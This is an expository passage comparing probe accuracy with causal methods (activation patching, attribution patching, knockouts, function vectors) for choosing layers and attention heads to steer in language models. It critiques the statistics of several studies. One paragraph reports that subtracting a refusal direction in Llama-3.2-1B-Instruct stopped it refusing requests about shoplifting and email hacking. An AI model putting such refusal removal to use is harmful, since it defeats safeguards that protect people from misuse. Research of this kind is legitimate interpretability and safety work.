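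This explanation is plausible, since Llama 3 is one of the families in which adjacent layers oppose each other, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Each layer has its own probe, so the added vector could remain in the residual stream but go undetected by later probes because they measure different directions. Checking whether the later layers' outputs oppose the added vector would distinguish the two possibilities. Steering eight layers also adds more in total than steering one, so part of the difference may come from the amount added and not from steering repeatedly.

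The direction also mattered. Steering at a single layer worked with a difference-in-means vector, and the effect did not fade as Bigelow and colleagues had seen with the probe's weights. The layer could evidently be steered, and the failure came from combining it with the probe's direction. Likewise, when steering a head fails, the head or the direction may be a poor choice, or the steering may need to continue over several layers.

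### Heads that matter but have poor probes

Probe ranking can also leave out a head that would be useful for steering. In the two-head example, head B ranks last because its class averages are only one standard deviation apart. Even that small difference changes the score, because the later layers are sensitive to the direction head B writes in. A real model could contain many heads like this, with noisy activations that still influence the output.

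Elazar and colleagues found a mismatch between probe accuracy and causal effect across BERT's layers. Removing part-of-speech information hurt BERT's prediction of hidden words most around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers. Someone who ranked the layers by probe accuracy would have missed the importance of layer 3.

A linear probe can even perform at chance on a head that the model relies on. The head may encode the information non-linearly, as in the earlier same-sign example, and a later MLP could still use it. The head may also do the same thing for both classes. Suppose a head marks the current text as a reply to a question, and the model needs this mark to write either verse or prose. The head's activation doesn't differ between the two, so a probe can't distinguish them, but setting the head's output to zero would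 disrupt both kinds of reply. In both cases the difference in means is zero or close to it, so steering such a head would require finding a direction another way.

### What probes are still useful for

Probes are still useful for choosing heads. They take little compute, and one set of recorded activations can serve for probes on many different labels. They can also narrow the search before a researcher runs causal tests, which take more compute. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a negative result from a probe can be more meaningful than a positive one. Elazar and colleagues likewise treat probing as a first step, because they reason that a model can't be using a property at a point where a probe can't find it at all.

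This reasoning is weaker when the probe is linear, because the model may use information that a linear probe can't detect. It also justifies discarding only heads whose probes score at chance, not those that merely score lower than others. A 75% cut-off, for instance, would remove head B before any causal test.

Probes narrow the search more for some behaviours than for others. For truthfulness in LLaMA-7B, the probes on many heads did no better than guessing, so a researcher could set those heads aside. *COMPASS* reports that probes on most of a model's attention heads can predict whether it will answer a maths problem correctly. Discarding the other heads would save little work, and the researcher would still have to find out which of the remaining heads affect the answer.

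## How often are the best-read places poor places to steer?

Researchers can test whether probe accuracy is a good guide to steering by training a probe at each candidate place in a model, steering at each place in the same way, and seeing whether behaviour changes most where the probes are most accurate. Most such comparisons concern layers, because a model has a few dozen layers and often a thousand or more heads. For a layer, researchers train the probe on the whole residual stream and add the steering vector directly to it.

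### Concepts that are easy to detect and hard to steer

ITI had worked for truthfulness. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) also used probe accuracy to choose where to steer, but towards humour, creativity, quality and appropriateness. They used two Llama-2 and two Mistral models with seven billion parameters each. For each concept, they trained probes at every layer on the first 16 tokens of an assistant's reply, then steered the 8, 16, 24 or 32 layers with the most accurate probes. They scored each set-up by the change in the share of replies that showed the concept, relative to the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

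Appropriate behaviour here means answering harmless requests and refusing toxic ones. The best probes detected it with about 90% accuracy in the late layers of Llama-2's chat model and about 85% in Mistral's instruction-tuned model. Steering along the appropriateness vector changed how willing the models were to comply with any request, but didn't make them better at telling harmless requests from toxic ones. von Rütte and colleagues call this somewhat unexpected. Their dataset pairs both kinds of request with both a compliant and a refusing reply, so compliance alone should have been a poor predictor of the label.

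Steering worked for humour, creativity and quality at some settings, but no setting worked for every concept and model. More accurate detection was clearly associated with stronger steering only for truthfulness, the concept on which ITI was developed. For the other concepts, the relationship was weak or absent. Logistic regression probes detected concepts most accurately, but steering with the difference in means had a higher average score in three of the four models. In the base Mistral model, the difference in means averaged 0.406, compared with 0.204 for logistic regression.

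This result was an early warning that a model's concept can be easy to detect but hard to steer, but it didn't test where to steer. Von Rütte and colleagues steered either the layers with the best probes or all 32 layers, and never tried a set of layers with worse probes for comparison. So appropriateness may have been hard to steer from anywhere.

### A 26-fold gap between layers

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, varied the layer. They studied three models that accept text, audio and images, and steered them towards emotions such as joy. They trained probes to recognise an emotion from audio or images and tested them on text, so high accuracy at a layer means that the layer represents the emotion similarly across media. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probe accuracy peaked at layer 27, the last of its 28 layers (numbered from 0).

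At each layer, Wang and colleagues took the difference in mean activations between emotional and neutral examples and removed its components along the two directions in which the activations varied most. They scaled the resulting steering vector to 12% of the length of the stream vector they added it to. The model then replied to 30 neutral prompts, and a separate classifier estimated the probability that each reply expressed joy.

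| Layers steered | Change in joy probability | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (best probe) | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |

The paper's main result is that steering in the middle-to-late layers works about 26 times better than steering at the best-read layer. That figure divides the effect of steering four layers (0.549) by the effect of steering one (0.021). Moving the single edit from layer 27 to layer 18 accounts for 0.131 of the difference, and adding three more layers accounts for the other 0.397. Wang and colleagues argue that position matters more than the number of layers, because steering layer 18 alone has seven times the effect of steering layer 27. But the effect at layer 27 is indistinguishable from zero, so any ratio based on it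 is unstable. If the true value were 0.10, which is well inside the interval, the sevenfold gap would shrink to about 1.5. The interval for layer 18 also includes zero. Comparing the four layers in the table with four late layers would have been fairer.

Layer 27 is also an unusual place to steer because it is the last layer. A vector added to its output passes only through the final normalisation and the final matrix, so no later head can carry it to other positions and no later MLP can process it. A poor result there is weak evidence about how well probe accuracy would work for choosing among the other 27 layers.

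A sweep of all 28 layers gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues steered each layer separately towards three emotions, at two strengths, with 20 prompts and five random seeds, for a total of 16,800 replies. Steering had almost no effect in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. Joy responded most at layer 18 (+0.194), anger at layer 17 (+0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (+0.040). These peaks are probably overestimates, because each is the highest of 28 noisy results, and the effect for sadness is already small. Still, the pattern across layers supports the paper's main claim for this model, that the best-read layer was a poor place to steer, even if "26 times" is the wrong measure of how poor.

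Averaged over the emotions, steering at the higher strength worked best at layer 20. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 27, but it had already reached 95% of that peak by layer 20. Choosing the earliest layer with close to the maximum accuracy would have worked well here.

That rule wouldn't have worked for all three models. In Phi-4-Multimodal the best probe was at layer 25 and the best steering at layer 15, but in MiniCPM-o-4.5 the best probe was at layer 10 and the best steering at layer 19. Wang and colleagues stress that the best steering layers all fell between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best-read layers ranged from 29% to 100%. Three models are a small sample for identifying such a range, and MiniCPM's place in it is doubtful. Steering four of its layers towards joy raised the joy probability by only 0.022, with an interval that included zero, so which layer came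 out best may be mostly noise.

To explain the gap, Wang and colleagues suggest that steering needs two things, information about the concept and enough later layers to act on a change. They write this as

effect at layer L ∝ max(0, probe accuracy at L − θ) × max(0, layers remaining after L − τ)

where θ and τ are thresholds (this θ is unrelated to ITI's direction). The formula explains how a last layer with an excellent probe can have no effect. They fitted both thresholds separately to each model, though, so its exact prediction of layer 20 for Qwen is weak support. For MiniCPM it was nine layers off even after fitting.

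### Reading a layer with the model's own output matrix

A trained probe can use any direction in the residual stream, including one that never affects the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tests the logit lens, an alternative that needs no training. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and final matrix directly to the stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A layer's logit-lens score is the share of prompts for which the correct token has the highest logit, such as "Thursday" after "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,".

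Billa's main experiments use Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five kinds of task with one-token answers: arithmetic, geography, sequences, word forms and analogies. For each task he picked a target answer, such as "9" for arithmetic or "November" for sequences. He computed the difference in means between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers, added it at one layer while the model processed the other prompts, and measured the rise in the target's probability.

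The logit-lens score was zero for every task up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering improved in roughly the same layers. The rank correlation between score and steering effect across the 26 layers ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 for the five tasks. Part of this correlation comes from depth, because both quantities increase towards the end of the model. With depth held constant, the correlation over all tasks was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer statistically significant.

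Billa also used a trained probe, a logistic regression on the full stream, to choose the layer. Three tasks had enough examples of the target answer for this test. The table shows how much steering at the layer each rule selected raised the target's probability.

| Task | Best of all layers | Highest logit-lens score | Always layer 24 | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
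| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The trained probe's failure varies widely by task. On sequences it chose a layer where steering did almost nothing, but on arithmetic it chose one that gave 87% of the best possible effect. The logit lens did better on all three tasks, but so did always steering at layer 24, which requires no measurement. The logit-lens results also depend on excluding the final layer. When that layer is included, the logit lens picks it for geography and gets only 0.1% of the best effect.

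The trained probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, so their accuracy gave little basis for choosing one. Billa's explanation is that the stream has 2,304 dimensions, enough for logistic regression to separate any two groups. That can't fully explain the high accuracy, because cross-validation tests a probe on prompts it has not seen. Unequal group sizes may matter more. Only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November", so if the probe had to separate those 10 from the rest, a classifier that always predicted "not November" would have been right 97.7% of the time. The probes may have failed as a way to choose a layer partly because accuracy was a poor way to score them.

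The logit lens also reads activations without changing the model, but it has the advantage of reading them through the same matrix that produces the output. In the first-order formula, this amounts to replacing the gradient g with a vector computed from the final matrix. However, the score, as Billa defines it, applies only to behaviours that a single token can show.

Billa also asked whether the score predicts which concepts can be steered at all. Across up to 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, a pair's highest logit-lens score correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Many pairs had scores and effects close to zero, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Among pairs with a score above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two models and stayed above 0.8 in the other three.

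Billa's best layers for Gemma, from 22 to 24, are close to the end of the model and well outside the band that Wang and colleagues recommend. The most likely reason is that the behaviours differ. Steering in a late layer can raise the probability of one token just before the model outputs it, whereas a joyful tone has to shape many tokens in a reply of up to 80. If so, no fixed depth will suit every behaviour, and researchers can't just replace probe accuracy with a rule such as "steer two thirds of the way up".

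### When the two rankings agree

Probes look better in a correlation across all layers than in a comparison of only the best-read and best-steered layers. The first three rows below come from Wang and colleagues. The other two come from a speech recognition study, *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026).

| Model and label | Correlation of probe accuracy with steering effect | Best-read layer | Best-steered layer |
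|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | 0.45 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, emotion | 0.55 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, emotion | 0.36 | 10 | 19 |
| Whisper, speaker's sex | 0.004 | 9 | 23 |
| HuBERT, speaker's age | 0.64 | 13 | 12 |

Before running their experiments, Wang and colleagues decided to count reading and steering as dissociated if the correlation between them across layers was below 0.30, or if the best layer for reading and the best layer for steering were at least five apart. All three models met only the second criterion. In each model, layers with better probes tended to be better places to steer, but the layer with the best probe was the wrong choice. This can happen because the correlation reflects all the layers, including early ones where neither reading nor steering works well, while choosing a layer depends only on the top of the ranking.

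Speech recognisers make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others, and Bourrel and colleagues tested whether steering could narrow the gap. They added a vector that moved, for example, teenagers' recordings towards those of people in their forties, whom the model transcribed more accurately. They then measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words the model gets wrong.

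For Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, the accuracy of probes for the speaker's sex did not help identify the layers where steering reduced errors. For HuBERT, the accuracy of probes for age did help, and the layer where they were most accurate was next to the one where steering worked best. When steering used the probe's weights instead of the difference in means, the correlation between probe accuracy and steering success was −0.29 for Whisper, which was not statistically significant. With the same method on a second collection of recordings, the correlation was 0.51 for HuBERT and age.

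The contrast may depend more on how much there was to improve than on the probes. Whisper's error rates for men and women differed by only 0.76 percentage points, while HuBERT's for teenagers and people in their forties differed by 9.9. When steering can barely change the outcome, a ranking of layers by its benefit is mostly noise, so nothing will correlate with it. Even the largest reduction in error rate was below 0.7 percentage points in the 22 settings that the researchers re-ran, most of which had looked promising in an earlier search.

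The test was also harder for these probes than for the emotion probes, because they were trained to predict traits such as the speaker's age, while steering was judged by its effect on transcription mistakes. A probe for age finds what distinguishes teenagers' speech, which may not be what causes the mistakes. In one setting with a third model, Wav2Vec2, steering men's recordings towards women's raised the share that the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.9%, while the word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%.

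Probe accuracy and steering effect agree most closely for refusal. In a smaller experiment on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa measured how accurately the difference in means separated 40 harmful requests from 40 harmless ones at each layer, which is effectively the accuracy of a simple probe. Across the eight layers where he also steered, the correlation between this accuracy and the steering effect was 0.945. At layer 13 the direction separated the requests perfectly, and subtracting it stopped the model from refusing requests for help with shoplifting or hacking an email account. At layer 0, where separation was 65% accurate, subtracting it changed nothing. However, accuracy reached as high as 88% in the first three layers, where steering had no useful effect.

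### The same question for heads

There is less evidence for heads. *REAL* (2025) warns that steering the wrong heads can severely degrade a model's performance. It replaces the linear probe with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct each head's activations. Like a probe, the autoencoder learns from recorded activations. *COMPASS* (2026) instead scores heads by the effect their output should have on the model's next token, and compares the result with ITI.

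The model first answers maths problems with a prompt that asks for only the answer, without working. Each attempt counts as correct or incorrect, and the head's direction θ is the difference between its mean activations for the two groups, scaled to length one, as in ITI. The activations come from the last token of the prompt.

The next step is to find out how correct and incorrect answers begin. Let p₊ be the distribution of first tokens among correct answers and p₋ the distribution among incorrect ones. In the paper's example, correct answers often begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and incorrect ones with a dollar sign that opens a formula. With W_U for the model's final matrix, the score of a head is

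s = (p₊ − p₋) · (W_U W_O σθ)

Steering the head with α = 1 adds the vector W_O σθ to the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by W_U gives the predicted change in each token's logit. The score is high if these changes favour tokens that begin correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Suppose "To" begins 50% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, the dollar sign begins 10% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, and every other token begins both equally often. If steering a head raises the logit of "To" by 2 and lowers that of the dollar sign by 1, the head scores 0.3 × 2 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 0.9.

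*COMPASS* steers the eight highest-scoring heads within a band of late layers. Although it is instructed not to write a derivation, the steered model tends to begin with "To" and then write a short one, which is why it gets more answers correct. The table gives accuracies on three sets of maths problems, from school exercises (GSM8K and SVAMP) to competition problems (MATH-500).

| Model and problems | No steering (%) | ITI (%) | *COMPASS* (%) |
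|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 66.8 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SVAMP | 81.0 | 68.7 | 85.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 42.4 | 23.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 71.9 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 81.0 | 44.3 | 90.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 55.2 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemma4-12B, GSM8K | 49.4 | 22.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemma4-12B, SVAMP | 74.7 | 64.0 | 79.3 |
| Gemma4-12B, MATH-500 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 79.8 |

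ITI made the model worse in eight of nine cases, which the paper takes as confirmation that heads chosen by probe accuracy are poor places to steer. The exception is Llama on GSM8K, where ITI gained seven points. But these results don't isolate the choice of heads. ITI could take its eight heads from any layer, while *COMPASS* was restricted to late ones. The same α can also add a much larger total vector to the residual stream with one set of heads than with another. The paper corrects for this when comparing its own bands of layers, but it ran ITI at a fixed range of strengths, from 8 to 32.

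The range of strengths searched probably explains much of the damage. With α = 0, ITI leaves the model unchanged and Llama solves about 42% of the MATH-500 problems, so a search that included small strengths would be very unlikely to end at 23.6%. The result shows that pushing those heads by at least eight standard deviations hurt accuracy, but a gentler push might have had no effect or even helped.

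A second experiment is cleaner because it fixes the layers, direction, strength and number of heads, and varies only which heads are steered. On MATH-500, accuracy was 40.8% without steering and 45.0% when the eight highest-scoring heads were steered. Steering those same heads in a random direction gave 39.7%. Steering eight random heads from the same layers gave 41.1%, barely better than no steering. The original ITI study lacked this last control, which suggests that the choice of heads matters even within the same layers.

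The 3.9-point gap is only suggestive, however, because with 500 problems each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.2 points, although using the same problems throughout makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The unsteered accuracy also differs from the 42.4% in the main results, and that discrepancy is large relative to the gain. Larger effects on GSM8K make it more plausible that these heads matter. Steering only the top-ranked head there raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and reversing the direction at all the chosen heads cut it to 46.8%.

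Neither experiment compares the two ways of choosing heads on equal terms. The first steers heads with accurate probes, but the layers and steering strength vary. The second steers random heads instead. A direct test would take the eight heads with the most accurate probes from the same late layers and steer them with equal strength.

The *COMPASS* score also does not measure causal mediation, because it skips the later layers and so estimates only a head's direct effect on the logits. A head in the middle of the model that works through those layers can have a large effect but a score near zero. This may partly explain why the paper finds almost no positive scores in the first two thirds of the network. The estimate should be most accurate in the last layer, where the direct route is nearly the only one.

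The score also predicts the result of an artificial push, not the head's indirect effect when the prompt changes. Measuring the indirect effect requires running the model with the head's activation changed, or at least computing a gradient through all the later layers. Because the score uses only the first token, it works better for a behaviour that an opening "To" can start than for one such as writing verse.

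Across these comparisons, probe accuracy is an unreliable guide to where steering will work. It is usually better than guessing for choosing layers, but it can't be trusted to pick the single best one. For heads, whether it is better than guessing is uncertain without a comparison on equal terms. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues attempted such a comparison by steering probe-selected and causally selected heads in the same way.

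## How does causal mediation measure what a head does?

Causal mediation analysis measures a head's effect by changing the head's activation and running the rest of the model, so the result includes how later layers process the change. The *COMPASS* score instead estimates the effect from the final matrix alone.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis comes from statistics, where researchers wanted to separate the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. James Robins and Sander Greenland defined direct and indirect effects in 1992, and Judea Pearl developed the definitions further in 2001. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) illustrate them with Pearl's example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. The aspirin is a mediator,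 a variable on a path from the drug to the patient's health.

Let Y(x, m) be the outcome with treatment x and mediator value m, where x = 1 if the patient takes the drug and x = 0 if not. Let M₁ and M₀ be the amounts of aspirin the patient would take with and without the drug.

- The total effect is Y(1, M₁) − Y(0, M₀).
- The natural direct effect is Y(1, M₀) − Y(0, M₀). The patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
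- The natural indirect effect is Y(0, M₁) − Y(0, M₀). The patient doesn't take the drug but takes the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take.

Medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so they have to estimate these effects from groups of patients. But researchers can run a language model on the same prompt as often as they like and change one thing each time.

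Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by treating an edit to the prompt as the cause and a component of the model as the mediator. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. This change is the total effect of the edit. A component's indirect effect is the change that results from leaving the prompt unedited and setting only that component to the value it would have after the edit.

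The direct and indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect. Subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves Y(1, M₁) − Y(1, M₀), which is the mediator's effect when the patient has taken the drug. This equals the indirect effect only if aspirin works equally well with and without the drug. Vig and colleagues found that the two effects roughly added up to the total for the attention heads with the largest effects, which surprised them because a transformer is far from linear.

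In mediation analysis, the direct effect bypasses the head, and the head's indirect effect is everything the head does, including what it does through later layers. Research on transformers also uses "direct effect" to mean a head's own contribution to the final scores, without passing through later layers, as in the discussion of *COMPASS* above.

### Activation patching

Researchers measure a head's indirect effect with activation patching, which requires two prompts and a score for the output. For example, the original prompt might ask for prose and the contrasting prompt for verse. The score in this example is the log-odds of a verse answer against a prose answer, which is positive when verse is more likely.

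1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store the head's activation.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and record the score.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the head's activation with the stored one. Let the rest of the model respond normally and record the new score.

The indirect effect is the score from step 3 minus the score from step 2. In the following example, the probabilities are calculated as if verse and prose were the only possible answers.

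| Run | Log-odds of verse | Probability of verse | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −3 | 4.7% | |
| Contrasting prompt | +2 | 88.1% | 5 (total) |
| Original prompt, head A patched | −3 | 4.7% | 0 |
| Original prompt, head B patched | −2 | 11.9% | 1 |

Head A's activation may differ sharply between the two prompts, and a probe on it may have almost perfect accuracy, but moving the difference into the original run doesn't change the output. Head B accounts for a fifth of the total effect. To rank heads, researchers repeat step 3 for every head and average each head's effect over many pairs of prompts.

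The formula varies between papers. Mueller and colleagues subtract the patched score from the unpatched one, which reverses the sign. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave out the unpatched score, so heads A and B would score −3 and −2 instead of 0 and 1. Omitting it doesn't change the ranking, because it is the same for every head.

The direction of the patch matters more. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) patches activations from a prompt that doesn't produce the behaviour into one that does, which tests whether the behaviour depends on the component's usual value. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues patch the other way, from the verse prompt into the prose prompt, which tests whether the head's activation can produce the behaviour. This is closer to steering, which usually aims to produce a behaviour that the prompt alone would not.

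### Attribution patching

Activation patching takes one run per head for every pair of prompts. A model with 1,024 heads needs 51,200 patched runs for 50 pairs. The number of runs grows quickly if researchers also treat each token position separately or patch single neurons. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

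Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate from the gradient. Let S(a) be the score on the original prompt when the head's activation is a and the later layers respond normally. A first-order Taylor expansion around the original activation gives

S(a_contrast) ≈ S(a_orig) + u · (a_contrast − a_orig)

where u is the gradient of S with respect to the head's activation, measured at a_orig. Subtracting S(a_orig) from both sides gives the estimated indirect effect:

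indirect effect ≈ u · (a_contrast − a_orig)

This is the earlier formula for a small push, g·(W_O v), with the steering vector v replaced by the difference between two activations. The gradient u is g multiplied by the transpose of W_O. Suppose head B's activation is (4, 0.1) on the original prompt and (4, 1.1) on the contrasting one, and u is (0.5, 0.9). The difference is (0, 1), so the estimate is 0 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, close to the value of 1 from patching.

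One forward pass on each prompt gives both activations for every head, and one backward pass on the original prompt gives every gradient. Each pair therefore needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many heads the model has. For 50 pairs, that is 100 forward and 50 backward passes. (The formula that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print subtracts the activations in the opposite order. Taken literally, it would rank the heads backwards, so it is probably a misprint.)

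Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the estimate can miss an important component. One is saturation, when a function's gradient is almost zero at the original value. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first gets a weight of 0.999 because its score is 7 higher than the second's. If the contrasting prompt makes the first score 7 lower than the second, the weight falls by 0.998, but extrapolating from the original gradient gives a fall of only 0.013. Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow. The worst errors they found were in keys and queries, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights. Rankings based on patching a head's activation avoid this error because the patch comes after the head's own softmax, although later heads may still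 be saturated.

The other situation is cancellation, where a component's effects largely offset each other. Suppose a component raises the score by 2.0 through its own contribution to the output and lowers it by 1.8 through the later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 10%, the estimate is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true effect. To catch such cases, Kramár and colleagues recompute the estimates with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time and average their absolute values. Absolute values are enough to find components that matter, but a ranking for steering also needs the sign, because a head that lowers the score when patched would push the model away from the behaviour.

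They tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, mostly with short prompts and always with a single output token. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the other shortcuts they tried. They recommend using it to make a shortlist, then actually patching each component on the list. The second step identifies components whose effects the gradient overestimated, but it doesn't recover components left off the list. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to bound how large a missed effect could be. They compared rankings and did not check how close the estimated effect sizes were to the real ones.

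### Knockouts

A knockout sets a head's output to zero and measures how the score changes. It requires no contrasting prompt, though Sankaranarayanan and colleagues still need both a verse and a prose reply to compute the score. Mueller and colleagues also list the head's average output over many inputs as a possible replacement value.

Knockouts and patches can rank the same heads very differently. A knockout tests whether the model depends on a head's normal output, while a patch tests whether the head can carry the change from one prompt to the other. To first order, a knockout changes the score by u · (0 − a_orig). For head B, that is −4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.9, or about −2.1, although patching the same head raised the score by about 1. The results differ because the large first number in head B's activation, 4, is the same in both prompts, so patching leaves it unchanged while a knockout sets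 it to zero.

A head the model uses can also show little or no effect in these tests. If a head writes the same thing on both prompts, like the earlier one that marks the text as a reply, its patching effect is zero, even if knocking it out would disrupt the model's writing. If two heads carry the same information, knocking out either one may change little because the other remains.

The head may also never produce a zero activation on real text. In that case, the score could drop because the knockout disrupted the model in general, not because the head had anything to do with verse.

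### Function vectors

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early study that used causal mediation to choose heads and then steered models with those heads' outputs. The study gave models simple tasks through examples alone, such as ten words with their opposites followed by a new word, to find the heads that carry information about which task the examples show.

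For each task, "Function Vectors in Large Language Models" averages each head's output over many prompts with correct examples. It then shuffles the answers so that the examples no longer show a consistent task, and runs the model on these prompts while replacing one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's causal indirect effect on a prompt is how much this replacement raises the probability of the right answer. Its average indirect effect is the mean of these effects over prompts and tasks.

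In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters and 448 heads, Todd and colleagues selected the ten heads with the highest average indirect effects, most of them in the early-middle layers. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks after they added a vector to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. The layer average in the middle row is the mean of the whole residual stream at one layer on prompts with correct examples.

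| Vector added | Shuffled examples (%) | No examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 5.5 |
| Layer average | 79.5 | 9.5 |
| Function vector | 90.8 | 57.5 |

The test included only questions that GPT-J answers correctly when given ten good examples, so the function vector recovered more than half of that ability without any examples. It also worked in ordinary sentences. When the prompt was an unfinished sentence about a word's meaning, adding the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the word's opposite from 1.5% to 55.2%.

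These results show that a few heads chosen by mediation can supply a strong steering vector. They are weaker evidence that mediation chooses better heads than other methods, because the table compares ten selected heads with a whole layer, not with ten heads chosen by probe accuracy. The function vector also combines the outputs of heads from several layers and is added at a single layer, which may account for some of its advantage. The tasks have short answers, so the study doesn't show whether the same ranking would work for a behaviour such as writing verse.

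### Do different causal scores agree?

*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) scores heads without contrasting prompts and compares the results with mediation. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains all the gates together so that the model predicts the correct text as well as possible. A gate of 0 knocks out the head by removing its output.

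The gates are trained twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 (open) and once towards 0 (closed). If a head's gate stays open despite the pressure to close it, the head is "facilitating", or helping with the task. If the gate closes despite the pressure to open it, the head is "interfering". If the gate follows the pressure both times, the head is irrelevant.

To compare this with mediation, Nam and colleagues repeated the function-vector procedure on a Llama model with three billion parameters. Heads with average indirect effects more than three standard deviations above the mean had significantly higher facilitation scores than the other heads. So did heads that other researchers had linked to abstract patterns such as ABA through mediation tests. Heads that mediate a task tend to be facilitating, but many facilitating heads have little mediated effect. We would expect this if gating,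 like a knockout, also picks up heads that the model needs on every prompt.

The comparison was also lenient. The gates differed between training runs, so Nam and colleagues used each head's highest facilitation score over 10 or 20 runs. In their experiments on grammar tasks, around 70% of the heads in each model were facilitating in at least one of ten runs, but at most 1.5% were facilitating in all ten. They conclude that a model contains many overlapping groups of heads that can each do the task, and that whether a head helps depends on which other heads are active.

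### What the score depends on

An indirect effect is specific to the pair of prompts used to measure it. If the prompts differ only in the word "verse" or "prose", the score identifies heads that carry that difference, but not heads that would make a model write verse for some other reason. Nam and colleagues found that how a model learns its task can matter a great deal. They trained gates to preserve performance on tasks taught by examples while destroying it on the same tasks taught by written instructions. On a held-out task, turning singular nouns into plurals, accuracy fell only from 98% to 92% with examples, but from 98% to zero with instructions. The separation was less clean for some other tasks.

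Averaging over many pairs makes the ranking less dependent on any one pair, but it can also hide heads with specialised roles. Kramár and colleagues found a few components that had a real effect on only one prompt, for instance because they responded to a particular name.

The ranking also depends on which outputs the researcher scores. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150. They first selected heads using the words "various" and "successful", neither of which was a correct answer. Knocking out those heads removed 77% of that change when the answers were "yes" and "no", but 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Heads selected using "cat" and "dog" overlapped little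 with the original set. The original heads evidently carried some information about the symbols that affects many answers, but a ranking made with one pair of words was a poor guide for some other pairs.

Patching also puts the model in an artificial state. One head's output comes from a prompt for verse while the rest of the model is processing a prompt for prose, a combination that may never occur on real text. Later layers may respond to the mismatch in ways that reveal little about how the model normally works.

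Backup heads can also make a score misleading. If later layers compensate for a change, as in self-repair, patching a single head may have almost no effect. The low score is still useful to someone who plans to steer only that head, because the model may undo the steering too. But steering the head together with its backups could have a large effect.

### Choosing a set of heads

Most ranking methods evaluate heads one at a time and then steer the top few together. This works well if the heads' effects add up. Suppose steering head B or head C alone raises the score by 1, but they carry the same information, so steering both raises it by only 1.2. Head D raises it by 0.7 independently of the others. The top two heads are B and C, but steering B and D together would raise the score by 1.7.

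Vig and colleagues measured heads' effects on gender bias in GPT-2 by patching attention weights instead of the heads' outputs. The separate effects nearly added up to the effect of patching all the heads together, with a difference of at most 11.3%. In the small version of GPT-2, ten of the 144 heads were enough to match the joint effect, and many of the others reduced it.

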